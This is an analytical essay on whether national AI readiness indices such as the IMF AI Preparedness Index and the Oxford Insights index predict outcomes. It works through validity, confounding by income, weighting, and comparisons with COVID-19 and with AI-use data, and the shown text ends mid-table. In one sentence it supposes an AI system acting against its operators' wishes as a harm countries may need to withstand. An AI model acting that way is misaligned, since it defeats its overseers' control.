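# Can Societal Readiness for Advanced AI Be Measured in a Way That Predicts Anything?

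## What a readiness score is and what it means for one to predict

A readiness score is a number or rank meant to express how ready a society, an organisation or a technology is for something. Governments, international bodies and research groups publish such scores for epidemics, natural disasters, financial crises and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Some governments use them to set goals. Saudi Arabia's 2024 strategy for data and AI, for example, includes the goal of ranking among the world's top 15 countries, according to *Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025), a comparison of seven AI rankings. It remains unclear whether the countries that score well today will cope better with advanced AI. Advanced AI here means systems that match or exceed skilled people across much of intellectual work, including systems stronger than today's.

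In public health, a readiness score was published months before a pandemic. In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American security organisation, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first Global Health Security (GHS) Index. It rates 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The average score was 40.2, according to NTI's launch statement, *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019). The United States came first, with 83.5.

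When COVID-19 came, the United States had 6.9 million deaths from all causes in 2020 and 2021, according to *Excess all-cause mortality in the USA and Europe during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Rossen, Nørgaard and colleagues, 2022). The pattern of earlier years implied 5.8 million, and the difference of 1.1 million is the country's excess mortality. Adjusted for age, the American rate was 154.5 excess deaths per 100,000 people per year, compared with 110.4 in 25 European countries and regions, most of them in western Europe. At the European rate, about 391,000 fewer Americans would have died.

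One country's result proves little about the index's worth, because any index, good or useless, can be right or badly wrong about a single country. In April 2020, the index's publishers replied that first place had never meant adequate preparation (GHS Index's *The U.S. and COVID-19*). Whether the index failed depends on what it measured and on how the other 194 countries fared.

### Four meanings of "ready"

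The first problem with measuring readiness for AI is that the word has several meanings. A country may be ready to *build* AI, meaning it has the researchers, data centres and investors to train a leading model. It may be ready to *adopt* AI that others have built, so that farmers use it to raise yields and the tax office uses it to process returns. It may be ready to *adapt* to AI's effects, for example by retraining workers whose jobs disappear or giving people a way to appeal against an algorithm's decision. And it may be ready to *withstand* harm from AI, such as a wave of automated cyberattacks or a system that acts against its operators' wishes.

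A country can have one of these abilities without the others. Levy Yeyati uses "readiness" only for the capacity to adopt AI and "preparedness" for the capacity to adapt to it. He imagines a nation with excellent digital infrastructure and technically able officials, but rigid labour markets and weak social protection. It would adopt AI quickly but adapt to it badly. His framework barely covers the ability to withstand harm, apart from an entry for secure and resilient infrastructure.

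Each meaning of readiness needs to be tested against a different outcome, a later result that someone measures independently of the score. The share of firms using AI three years later would be a fair test of a score for adoption but not of a score for withstanding attacks, and heavy use might make a country more vulnerable.

### From hazard to outcome

Several steps lie between a readiness score and the harm it is meant to predict. The first is a hazard, such as a new virus. The second is exposure, which determines how hard the hazard hits a given place and includes how many infected travellers arrive, how old the population is and how closely people live together. The third is capacity, meaning the laboratories, hospital beds, trained staff and written plans that could help in a crisis, whether or not anyone uses them. People then have to use that capacity competently and in time. The outcome,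 here the number of deaths, depends on all of these steps. A country with twice the capacity of its neighbour but five times the exposure may well have more deaths.

Harm from AI would follow the same chain. The hazard might be a system that can find software flaws faster than people can repair them. Hospitals and power companies that run the flawed software are exposed to it. A national cybersecurity agency is an example of capacity, and use is whether the hospitals and companies act on its warnings. The length of the blackouts is an outcome.

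Readiness scores mostly measure capacity, because an analyst at a desk can establish that a law, a laboratory or a plan exists, but can hardly establish in a quiet year that a government will act well under pressure. The GHS Index consists of 140 questions that researchers answered from public information alone. In its *United States* profile for 2019, the country scored 100 out of 100 for emergency planning, 0 for exercising its response plans and 0 for public confidence in government. The last two items bear on whether a country will use the capacity it has, but the index contains few such items, and the two zeros are not visible in the total score of 83.5. The GHS Index conceded in its April 2020 statement that capacity is not enough if a country fails to make full use of it.

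So even a flawless measure of capacity could predict deaths only weakly. It would predict them well only if exposure and use differed little between countries, or rose and fell with capacity.

### Four kinds of validity

Psychologists developed most of the vocabulary for judging scores while debating mental tests, and it applies to country scores with little change.

*Predictive validity* is the degree to which a score fixed in advance correlates with the outcome it is meant to predict. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) give the classic example of an employer who does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but does care about something a block test may predict. The score must come before the outcome. If an investigator measures both at about the same time, Cronbach and Meehl call this concurrent validity. Concurrent validity is weaker because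 a score compiled during a crisis may already reflect how the crisis is going.

*Incremental validity* is what a score adds to a prediction that already uses other information. Hunsley and Meyer (2003), in *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment*, trace the idea to the psychologist Lee Sechrest, who argued in 1963 that a test should improve on what one can learn from easily collected data, not just beat chance. For example, a college that already has applicants' school grades may ask whether an entrance test helps predict how they will do. Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues (2025), in *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges*, found that it does at elite American colleges, where test scores predicted first-year grades far better than school grades did. *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at a Public University System*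 (2026) found the reverse at a large urban public system. A test's incremental validity therefore depends on whom one is comparing and what one already knows about them.

A score has *convergent validity* if it agrees with other measures of the same thing, as two bathroom scales should agree on a person's weight. It has *discriminant validity* if it can be told apart from measures of different things. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) gives the example of a depression questionnaire, which should not measure anxiety instead.

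Failures of discriminant validity are easy to overlook because a test keeps its name whatever it measures. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 AI models through 56 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with a scoring rule. One widely reported benchmark for social bias produced rankings closer to those of reasoning tests than to those of other bias tests, so it may well measure reasoning. Similarly, a national readiness score might measure wealth instead of readiness.

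### Correlation, regression and the problem of income

Researchers usually measure how closely two quantities go together with a correlation, written *r*. It runs from −1, where one quantity falls in an exact straight line as the other rises, through 0, where there is no straight-line relation, to +1, where both rise together in an exact straight line. The square of *r* is the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.4 accounts for only about 16% of the variation.

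Correlation can be used to check any of these kinds of validity, but a high correlation for one kind doesn't establish another, because two scores can agree when both leave out the same factors. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (2020) reports a correlation of 0.82 between the GHS Index and the Joint External Evaluation, in which outside experts assess a country's outbreak defences for the World Health Organization, though neither correlated well with early COVID-19 deaths.

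A high correlation with the outcome can mislead too. Suppose eight countries receive scores and then go through an epidemic. All the figures here are invented.

| Country | Income | Readiness score | Deaths per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Low | 20 | 300 |
| B | Low | 30 | 340 |
| C | Low | 40 | 340 |
| D | Low | 50 | 300 |
| E | High | 60 | 120 |
| F | High | 70 | 80 |
| G | High | 80 | 80 |
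| H | High | 90 | 120 |

Across all eight countries, the correlation between score and deaths is −0.86, but this comes entirely from the gap between the four rich countries and the four poor ones. Within each group, the correlation is zero. Among the poor countries, for example, country D scores 30 points higher than country A but has the same death rate.

Regression quantifies this by fitting a line through the data. The slope of the line, called a coefficient, is the change in the outcome associated with one extra point of score. Across all eight countries, each extra point is associated with about 4.2 fewer deaths per 100,000. A coefficient "holding income constant" is the change associated with an extra point among countries with the same income. In the table, that coefficient is 0, compared with −4.2 when income is ignored. Real studies usually enter income per head as a figure instead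 of dividing countries into two groups, but the logic is the same.

Income is a confounder in this example, a third factor that affects both readiness scores and deaths. Rich countries can pay for laboratories and for officials who write plans, which raises their scores. They may also have healthier populations and better-staffed hospitals, which lowers their deaths whatever the plans contain. The invented index has predictive validity, since its scores could have been used to predict roughly where deaths would be high. But it has no incremental validity, because knowing which countries were rich would have allowed equally good predictions.

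Real AI readiness scores are open to the same suspicion. In Levy Yeyati's regressions, income per head and a marker for countries in Latin America and the Caribbean together accounted for 43% of the variation in the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index and 39% in the government readiness index of the consultancy Oxford Insights. Either score should therefore correlate with almost anything that money improves.

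An association can fade among similar countries even without a confounder, because correlations shrink when the cases differ too little in their scores. *Restricted Range*, a page from a statistics textbook, gives a correlation of 0.63 between grip strength and a second measurement among 147 workers, but only 0.47 among the 73 with the strongest grip, because leaving out the weaker half narrows the range of scores. Splitting a sample also leaves fewer cases in each part, which makes a modest but real effect hard to detect.

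In *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared GHS scores with excess mortality in 59 countries. Higher scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but the association weakened once they separated advanced economies from emerging ones. They attribute the pooled result largely to the difference between the two groups. That seems the most likely explanation, since scores still varied a good deal within each group, though the groups are too small to rule out a modest effect. The study is good evidence of confounding, but it doesn't test a forecast made in advance, because it used the 2021 edition of the index, which appeared when the pandemic was well under way.

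### Ranks, levels and other uses

A correlation doesn't measure how bad outcomes are overall. If every death rate in the table were ten times higher, *r* would still be −0.86 and the countries would be in the same order. An index could therefore rank countries perfectly without showing that all of them were about to do terribly.

The 2019 GHS Index ranked countries and also made a claim about their overall level of readiness. NTI announced that no country was fully prepared for an epidemic, and that even the 60 high-income countries averaged only 51.9. A few months later the index's publishers presented the pandemic as proof of this. They had a point, and it partly explains the United States' result, since a country could rank first and still be far from ready. But any serious pandemic would confirm the forecast that countries are "not fully prepared". A more precise forecast would state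 how much harm to expect at a score of 50 or 80, which the index doesn't do. Evidence about levels is also scarcer, because one pandemic provides nearly two hundred national results for checking a ranking but only one result for the world as a whole.

A readiness score can serve purposes other than prediction. The founders of the GHS Index wanted it to help countries find gaps in their defences and track their progress, and to help citizens hold officials to account. Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, argue on such grounds that prediction is the wrong test for scores of this kind. A list of missing laboratories, for example, can be useful to a health minister even if it forecasts epidemic deaths badly. Income per head may forecast those deaths tolerably well but give the minister nothing to act on. Still,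 using a list of gaps assumes that filling them would reduce the harm, and that causal claim needs evidence as much as a forecast does.

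## How national AI readiness scores are built

Most national AI readiness scores are composite indices. Analysts choose a set of indicators, such as internet users per 100 people, convert them to a common scale and take a weighted average. They have to choose the indicators and weights by judgement, because there is no record yet of how countries fare when advanced AI arrives.

The AI Preparedness Index (AIPI) of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) is a good example to examine because the IMF publishes its formula and full list of indicators. The index is meant to show how prepared 174 economies were to adopt AI as of 2023. It does not cover the ability to invent AI, so it can include countries that will never train a leading model.

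### The AI Preparedness Index

The IMF's methodology note *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)*, last revised in December 2024, lists 29 indicators in four dimensions. The data come from eight institutions, including the World Bank, the World Economic Forum and the Universal Postal Union.

| Dimension | Number of indicators | Examples | Share of total score per indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | 10 | Internet users, fixed telephone lines, secure servers, postal reliability | 2.5% |
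| Human capital and labour market policies | 11 | Schooling, science graduates, retraining, social protection | 2.3% |
| Innovation and economic integration | 6 | Research spending, credit to the private sector, tariffs | 4.2% |
| Regulation and ethics | 2 | How well the law adapts to digital business; government effectiveness combined with voice and accountability | 12.5% |

Some of these indicators are only loosely related to AI. The IMF includes fixed telephone lines because they reflect the maturity of a country's communications, and postal reliability because a dependable post needs good logistics, digital technology and skilled staff. Those reasons are sensible, but a country that skipped landlines and went straight to mobile phones loses points, and there is no obvious reason it would be slower to use AI. Only one of the 29 indicators, a measure of scientific papers and patents on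 frontier technologies, concerns AI directly. *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* (Puerta Pereira, 2025) lists the reliance on broad indicators among the AIPI's limitations.

Because the index uses broad indicators, it probably measures long-run development as much as anything to do with AI. In *Beyond the AI Divide*, Mandon (2025) searched 67 historical, political and economic variables for predictors of the 2023 scores. Countries with longer life expectancy, more higher education and larger economies in 1960 tended to score higher.

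People can disagree even about whether an indicator should raise or lower a country's score. The IMF treats flexible wages as a strength because firms that set their own pay can compete for people with the right skills. But the IMF concedes in its note that centralised bargaining might help workers to retrain and protect their rights, so an index of how well countries adapt to AI could reasonably count flexible wages as a weakness.

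None of the 29 indicators shows whether a country could respond to harm from an AI system. Secure internet servers come closest to a defence, and retraining schemes and social protection would help people who lose their jobs. But a country could get full marks without an agency that investigates AI incidents or a plan for responding to automated cyberattacks.

### Rescaling and averaging

The indicators come in different units, and nobody can average telephone lines with years of schooling. The IMF therefore converts each one to a scale from 0 to 1 with the formula

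(*x* − min) / (max − min)

where *x* is the country's own figure, and min and max are the lowest and highest figures among all the countries. Suppose the country with the fewest landlines has none and the country with the most has 50 per 100 people. A country with 10 then scores 10/50, or 0.2. For items where less is better, such as the cost of internet access, the IMF turns the scale round so that a higher number is still an advantage.

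This kind of score places a country between the worst and the best in the sample. If the leading country cut its landlines from 50 to 40, the country with 10 would rise from 0.2 to 0.25 without adding any. A more serious problem is that the best country on each indicator gets a 1, however poor its performance. A high AIPI score therefore means that a country is ahead of others, but can't show that it has enough of anything the index measures.

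The IMF then averages the rescaled indicators within each dimension and averages the four dimensions, so each dimension contributes at most 0.25 to the total. As a result, an indicator counts for more when its dimension has fewer indicators. Regulation and ethics has only two, so each of them counts five times as much as fixed telephone lines. This ratio follows from how many indicators the staff found for each dimension, and nothing in the IMF's note suggests that anyone chose it to reflect the indicators' relative importance.

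As a check, the IMF recalculated the index with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of indicators that captures the most variation between countries. The IMF reports that the results were equivalent, which is mildly reassuring about the weights within each dimension. But it applied the technique to each dimension separately, rescaled the four results to run from 0 to 1 and added them up, so the four dimensions still counted equally. The check also can't show whether the indicators were the right ones, since it uses no information about how AI adoption went.

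Missing data is a further problem. Until December 2024, a country could get a score for a dimension with data for fewer than a quarter of its indicators. The IMF then tightened the rule and withdrew the overall scores of nine economies, including Taiwan, Uzbekistan and Somalia. Under the new rule, two of six indicators are still enough for a score on the innovation and economic integration dimension.

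### The IMF's own cautions

The IMF warns that several indicators in its AIPI record perceptions, such as what survey respondents think of their country's labour market. By the labels in the IMF's note, ten of the 29 indicators are of this kind. They include the only two indicators for regulation and ethics, so they make up about 45% of the total score. Because the index relies on perceptions, the IMF calls it an "indicative measure" for finding areas to improve and advises against using it to rank countries.

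The note also acknowledges that the institutions an economy needs to absorb AI "are still uncertain". This limitation is more serious than the surveys' reliance on perceptions, which better data would fix. No one can tell whether the index includes the right institutions without knowing which ones matter.

The figures are also a few years old. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) uses AIPI data downloaded from the IMF on 20 October 2026, when the observations were still from 2023. Schooling and telephone networks change slowly, so much of the score may still be roughly right, but it can't reflect any AI law, safety institute or retraining scheme that a country has introduced since 2023.

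### How weights can reverse a ranking

The choice of weights can decide which of two countries looks readier. In this invented example, country A has excellent networks and research but weaker skills and regulation, while country B is more even across all four areas.

| Dimension | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Human capital and labour market policies | 0.5 | 0.7 |
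| Innovation and economic integration | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Regulation and ethics | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| **Average with equal weights** | **0.650** | **0.625** |
| **Average with human capital and regulation counted double** | **0.583** | **0.650** |

A leads with equal weights. A government that cares more about adapting to AI than about adopting it fast might count human capital and regulation double. A's score would then be (0.9 + 2 × 0.5 + 0.8 + 2 × 0.4) / 6, or 0.583, and B's would be 0.650. B overtakes A once those two dimensions count more than 1.2 times as much as the others.

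The method of averaging also affects the ranking. An ordinary average lets a strength fully offset a weakness, so A's fast networks compensate for its poor regulation. A geometric mean, which here multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, penalises uneven results. It puts B ahead, by 0.619 to 0.616, even with equal weights. Whether the penalty is right depends on whether strength in one area can actually make up for weakness in another. Fast networks can't replace a missing regulator when a faulty system has to be taken off the market, but they might well make up for a shortage of bank credit.

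Analysts can only argue about which weights are reasonable, because there is no outcome to test them against. Car insurers, by contrast, can weight risk factors by how well they predicted past accidents.

### The Government AI Readiness Index

The consultancy Oxford Insights has published eight editions of its Government AI Readiness Index. Unlike the AIPI, which covers whole economies, this index covers what governments can do. At the end of October 2026, the consultancy's website still listed the 2025 edition as the latest.

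Earlier editions scored governments on how ready they were to use AI in public services. For the 2025 edition, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) replaced this with a wider question: "To what extent can a government harness AI to benefit the public?" They argue that governments also promote AI in the wider economy and have to limit its harms, which grow as people use more capable systems for more important things. The new index covers 195 countries with 69 indicators, grouped into six pillars: policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience.

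The resilience pillar comes closer to measuring the ability to withstand harm than anything in the AIPI. It covers how a government manages the social, economic and environmental strains of widespread AI use, including whether it monitors and prepares for new national security risks. But it has little influence on the total. The 2024 edition weighted its three pillars equally, according to Puerta Pereira. The published totals for 2025 fit different weights: 25% each for AI infrastructure and for development and diffusion, 15% each for governance and public sector adoption, and 10% each for policy capacity and resilience.

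Kenya scored 70.74 for resilience, the 18th-best result in the world, while the United Arab Emirates scored 43.15. That lead of almost 28 points counts for less than three points in the overall score, and the Emirates ranked 19th overall while Kenya ranked 68th. The resilience score is at least a better starting point than the overall score for judging which country could better cope with an AI-related emergency.

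Reversals like the one between countries A and B also occur with these real scores. If all six pillars counted equally, the United States, France and the United Kingdom would keep the top three places, but Denmark would climb from 11th to fifth and China would drop from eighth to 12th.

China's position is doubtful for another reason. Iida and colleagues think it probably understates the country's abilities, because outsiders see little of its government's AI projects and its technology industry runs largely apart from Western platforms. An index compiled from outside can include only visible readiness, so secrecy lowers a country's score, and a government that publishes a great deal may look more capable than it is.

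The policy capacity pillar seems especially open to this. Egypt and Serbia scored 100 on it, while Switzerland scored 39. The pillar is supposed to cover the ability to carry out AI policy as well as design it, but the gap more likely reflects which countries have published a national AI strategy than how well they can govern. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), a separate index of AI governance, has a similar limit. According to its methodology, it records whether governance measures exist and what they contain, but does not directly assess whether they work.

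Year-to-year changes in rank are even harder to interpret. Spain rose from 31st in 2024 to 13th in 2025, and China from 23rd to 8th. In the same year, the consultancy changed its central question, doubled the number of pillars and went from about 40 indicators to 69. Part of each rise may be real progress, but readers can't tell from the ranks alone how much came from the new method.

Mistakes can also move countries several places. Oxford Insights published the 2025 edition in December 2025 with incorrect scores and rankings, and replaced it in January. By then, people had already used the incorrect ranks as news about their countries. *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025), for example, reported that the Philippines was 49th and China sixth. In the corrected version they are 43rd and eighth.

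### The Sentience Readiness Index

The AIPI and the Oxford Insights index concern things that people can observe, such as whether firms and ministries use AI. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) applies the same methods to a much stranger possibility, that AI systems become sentient, meaning able to feel pleasure or suffering, and so deserve moral consideration. Published in March 2026, it rates how prepared 30 countries and the European Union are for this. The United Kingdom came first with 49 out of 100, and the average was 33.

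The total is a weighted average of six categories. Policy and the readiness of professions such as law and medicine count for 20% each. The other four, at 15% each, are institutional engagement, research, public discourse and adaptive capacity (a country's flexibility in dealing with new problems). Much of the evidence is indirect. Rost attributes the British lead partly to a 2022 law on animal sentience, which set up a committee to examine how government policy affects sentient animals. Mexico has the highest policy score, largely because its legislators have proposed many bills on AI in general.

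Rost's organisation, the Harder Problem Project, wrote a rubric for each category and prompted language models to give every jurisdiction an initial score against it. In the policy category, the models gave up to 25 points for each of four items, such as how flexible a country's legal definitions are. Reviewers then checked the scores and the models' reasons in several rounds, with input from the organisation's advisory board, and revised what they thought was wrong. No independent raters scored the countries blind, so there is no measure of how closely different raters would have agreed.

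The same model sometimes gave a country different scores on repeated runs. The Netherlands finished 19th with 32.35, but its runs ranged from 30.4 to 50.3, and the highest would have put it above the United Kingdom. Rost advises readers to rely on five broad tiers instead of exact ranks, but a country's tier can also change between runs. Rost describes the United States as one of the most stable cases, yet its runs ranged from 38.5 to 50.3, crossing the boundary at 40 between "minimally" and "partially" prepared.

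By contrast, the ranking hardly depends on the weights. When Rost weighted all six categories equally, the new ranking correlated at 0.995 with the original. Using a geometric mean also changed little, though Italy fell five places because its scores were so uneven, ranging from 5 for public discourse to 45 for adaptive capacity. The weights matter little because the categories mostly rise and fall together, with a single principal component accounting for 70.7% of the variation. Rost interprets this component as a general readiness factor. It might equally be the general quality of a country's institutions, or the language models' overall impression of the country, which could have influenced its score in every category. The ranking's stability under different weights is consistent with all three explanations.

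Rost presents the index as a baseline for finding gaps and does not claim that it predicts anything. Such a claim would be very hard to test. Deaths in an epidemic can be counted, but researchers have no accepted way to tell whether an AI system feels anything, and rival theories of consciousness can imply opposite answers for the same system. Suppose a government orders a company to stop running a system that appears to be in distress. The order may have been humane if the system can suffer, but if it can't, the government has shut down something useful for no reason. Until people can agree which of these happened, they can't check whether countries with higher scores make better decisions.

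## Whether AI readiness scores agree with each other and predict AI use

Researchers can test AI readiness scores without waiting for advanced AI. They can check whether scores from different publishers agree (convergent validity) and whether countries with high scores go on to use AI more. AI use is the natural outcome for testing a score meant to measure readiness to adopt AI, such as the AIPI.

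### How far the indices agree

Levy Yeyati compared the AIPI and the 2023 edition of the Oxford Insights index with five others. The news company Tortoise Media ranks countries by the strength of their AI industries. Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool mainly covers research and notable models. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes the Going Digital Toolkit, which covers digital technology in general. The AGILE Index and the Global Index on Responsible AI are newer and mainly cover how countries govern AI.

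Among the first five indices, the average correlation between pairs was 0.47. It fell to 0.33 when Levy Yeyati added the two newer ones, and the version that the Inter-American Development Bank published in March 2026 gives the same averages. Individual pairs vary widely. The Oxford Insights and IMF indices correlate at 0.93, and the Tortoise and Stanford indices at 0.88. But the IMF and Stanford indices correlate at only 0.32, and the Tortoise and OECD indices at 0.05, which is practically no relation.

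For some countries, the choice of index decides whether they look like leaders or laggards:

| Index | Countries covered | Estonia's rank | China's rank | India's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tortoise | 83 | 32 | 2 | 10 |
| Stanford | 36 | 32 | 2 | 4 |
| Oxford Insights | 183 | 21 | 23 | 45 |
| OECD Going Digital | 44 | 2 | 11 | 25 |
| IMF (AIPI) | 174 | 5 | 29 | 65 |
| AGILE | 40 | – | 1 | 34 |
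| Global Index on Responsible AI | 138 | 6 | 32 | 25 |

Some of this is expected, because the indices have different aims. China has a large AI industry and publishes a lot of research, so it ranks second in both the Tortoise and Stanford indices, but it ranks lower in the broader Oxford Insights and IMF indices. Estonia, which has admired digital public services but a small AI industry, shows the opposite pattern.

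The indices cover different numbers of countries, which exaggerates their disagreement. India's ranks range from 4th to 65th, but the first is out of 36 countries and the second is out of 174. Estonia ranks 32nd with both Tortoise and Stanford, which puts it in the upper half of Tortoise's list but near the bottom of Stanford's.

Coverage also affects the correlations, because two indices can only be compared on the countries they share. Oxford Insights and the IMF share well over a hundred, from the poorest to the richest. Comparisons with Stanford cover at most 36 countries, none of them in Latin America, and comparisons with the OECD cover at most 44. Correlations tend to be lower among similar countries, so the 0.93 and the 0.05 aren't directly comparable, as Levy Yeyati warns.

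A few very high scores can also inflate the correlation between short lists. Tortoise gives the United States 100 points, China 54 and the United Kingdom 30, and Stanford gives them about 75, 35 and 28. Levy Yeyati correlated scores rather than ranks, so the high scores of the United States and China probably account for much of the 0.88 correlation.

There is another reason to treat the average of 0.33 with some caution. Levy Yeyati reports that the Global Index on Responsible AI barely correlates with the other indices, but in his appendix, its governance score correlates at 0.79 with Oxford Insights' governance score and at 0.78 with the IMF's. An index's total score can correlate differently from its parts, but this gap is surprisingly large.

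The indices disagree even on parts with similar names, so differences in aims and coverage can't explain all of the disagreement. Across six indices, the scores for innovation and research correlate at 0.58 on average. The governance scores fall into two groups. In the first, the Oxford Insights score for governance and ethics correlates at 0.85 with the IMF's score for regulation and ethics. In the second, Tortoise's score for government strategy correlates at 0.73 with AGILE's score for governance instruments, and both appear to concern AI policy specifically. Correlations between the two groups are only 0.15 to 0.40. The AGILE figures come from 40 countries at most, but the pattern suggests that having AI policies is different from governing well, and that the IMF's score mostly reflects governing well.

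### Agreement and income

The Oxford Insights and IMF indices correlate at 0.93, but they could agree this closely just because they use similar inputs, whether or not those inputs make a country ready for AI. Both draw on infrastructure, skills, innovation and governance, and their scores in these areas correlate at between 0.75 and 0.92. The 0.93 is also for the old Oxford Insights index, which the consultancy redesigned for 2025.

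Income is the most obvious factor the two indices could share. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026), an IMF working paper, reports a correlation of 0.90 between the AIPI and the logarithm of income per head across 85 countries. (Taking the logarithm makes each doubling of income count as an equal step.) If a second index also had a 0.90 correlation with this measure of income, and the two indices had nothing else in common, they would correlate with each other at 0.90 × 0.90, or 0.81.

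The parts of the AIPI have the same problem. Their correlations with income run from 0.80 for regulation and ethics to 0.92 for digital infrastructure. Digital infrastructure correlates more strongly with income than with any of the other three dimensions. It correlates about as strongly with income as with the Oxford Insights infrastructure score (also 0.92). The two figures come from different sets of countries, but this is close to a classic example of failed discriminant validity.

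Levy Yeyati finds that richer countries have significantly higher total scores on six of the seven indices. The exception is Stanford's, which has only 36 countries to test. He also writes that the correlation between income and the indices is mostly rather weak, which seems to contradict this. But the correlations he gives for that claim cover only the innovation and research parts of six indices, and even there the IMF's correlates with income at 0.70.

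The two estimates of how closely the AIPI tracks income still differ. Fan and Nguyen's correlation of 0.90 means that income accounts for 81% of the variation in the AIPI, while in Levy Yeyati's regression income and a marker for Latin America and the Caribbean together account for only 43%. Fan and Nguyen's sample is smaller and leaves out countries with very little AI use, but Levy Yeyati's data may contain errors. The notes to one of his charts give 308 observations for the AIPI, which covers 174 economies. If the same data went into his regressions, mistakes in matching countries to their incomes could have weakened the relation. Fan and Nguyen's figure seems more reliable, at least for countries where people use AI enough to measure.

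### Readiness ranks and AI use

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who use generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. The United Arab Emirates came first with 70.1%. The United States was 21st with 31.3%, up from 24th place in late 2025. For the second quarter of 2026, the Emirati newspaper البيان reported 73.3% for the Emirates and 33% for the United States in *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026).

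These ranks look very different from those in the 2025 edition of the Oxford Insights index:

| Country | Readiness rank, Oxford Insights 2025 | Rank for AI use, early 2026 | Share of working-age people using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 21 | 31.3% |
| France | 2 | 5 | 47.8% |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 8 | 42.2% |
| Denmark | 11 | 22 | 31.2% |
| Spain | 13 | 6 | 44.2% |
| United Arab Emirates | 19 | 1 | 70.1% |

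The table covers only six countries from the upper end of an index, so it can illustrate but not test how well readiness predicts use. Across the world, readiness and use almost certainly rise together, since both are higher in rich countries. Microsoft estimates that 27.5% of working-age people use AI in the Global North, its term for the richer part of the world, compared with 15.4% in the Global South. The table suggests only that a readiness rank is a poor guide to use among countries that score well.

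Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* notes that the United States leads in AI infrastructure and in developing the most advanced models, but concludes that such leadership doesn't bring broad use by itself. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* attributes part of the gap to differences within the country, with less use in rural counties than in cities.

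Small differences in rank mean very little here. In late 2025, Denmark was 20th with 28.7% and the United States was 24th with 28.3%, so five countries were within half a percentage point of each other. An error of that size could not explain the gap between the United States and the United Arab Emirates, though a flaw in the method might explain part of it.

Microsoft bases its estimates on telemetry, the activity data that devices send back to the company. According to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026), the data come from more than a billion Windows devices. Microsoft adjusts for devices the data don't cover, using each country's mix of devices and operating systems, internet access and population. Where most people go online by phone, the estimates must depend heavily on these adjustments. Microsoft concedes that the measure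 isn't perfect but considers it the strongest available for comparing countries.

Microsoft adjusts its estimates for internet access, which makes sense because people without it can hardly use a chatbot. But the share of people online is also an indicator in the AIPI, so some of any correlation between the AIPI and Microsoft's estimates would come from using the same statistic in both.

The measure also counts every user equally, whether they asked a chatbot for one recipe during the period or are an engineer who used AI all day. It is therefore a reasonable measure of how far AI has spread but a poor one of how much an economy depends on it.

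AI use can also rise for reasons that have little to do with a country's readiness. In South Korea, use rose from 30.7% to 37.1% between late 2025 and early 2026, the largest rise among the leading countries. Microsoft credits government policies for some of South Korea's earlier progress, but also says that ChatGPT use there surged after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was much better at Korean. Japan's use grew by about a third from the first half of 2025 to early 2026, and Microsoft again points to better models. On one standard test of knowledge, accuracy in Japanese rose from about 50% with GPT-3.5 Turbo to about 80% with GPT-4o. A foreign company can quickly increase a country's AI use by releasing a better model, and an index of the country's schools, laws and networks will miss this change.

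### Testing one part of the AIPI

A readiness score such as the AIPI has incremental validity only if it explains differences in AI use that income does not. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has estimated that a country with 1% higher income per head has about 0.7% more Claude use per working-age person, an income elasticity of 0.7. At that rate, a country twice as rich as another would have about 62% more use per working-age person.

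Fan and Nguyen come closest to testing whether readiness scores predict AI use. They compared the AIPI's regulation and ethics score for 2023 with Claude use in three separate weeks between August 2025 and February 2026. The score therefore came before the outcome, as a test of prediction requires, but they chose their model afterwards and did not set out to test a forecast. Their main analysis covers 86 countries and excludes China, where Anthropic does not operate.

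Fan and Nguyen's outcome is the value of the working time AI saves, as a percentage of GDP. Anthropic sorts a sample of a million Claude conversations per week into work tasks and estimates how long each task takes with and without AI. Modifying existing software, for instance, takes an estimated 3.54 hours without AI and 0.30 hours with it, so one such conversation saves 3.24 hours, worth about $165 at the typical American wage for computing jobs. Fan and Nguyen value the hours at each country's wages, add them up and scale the total from Claude to all AI services.

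The table shows the results of adding variables to a regression that began with income alone. R² is the share of the variation in the outcome that the variables in a regression together account for. Every row also adjusts for growth in AI use between the three weeks.

| Variables in the regression | Coefficient for income | Coefficient for regulation and ethics | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income per head | 0.384 | – | 0.291 |
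| Plus English as an official language | 0.410 | – | 0.314 |
| Plus regulation and ethics | 0.070 | 9.955 | 0.403 |
| Plus unemployment, services, internet use and inequality | −0.043 | 8.918 | 0.440 |

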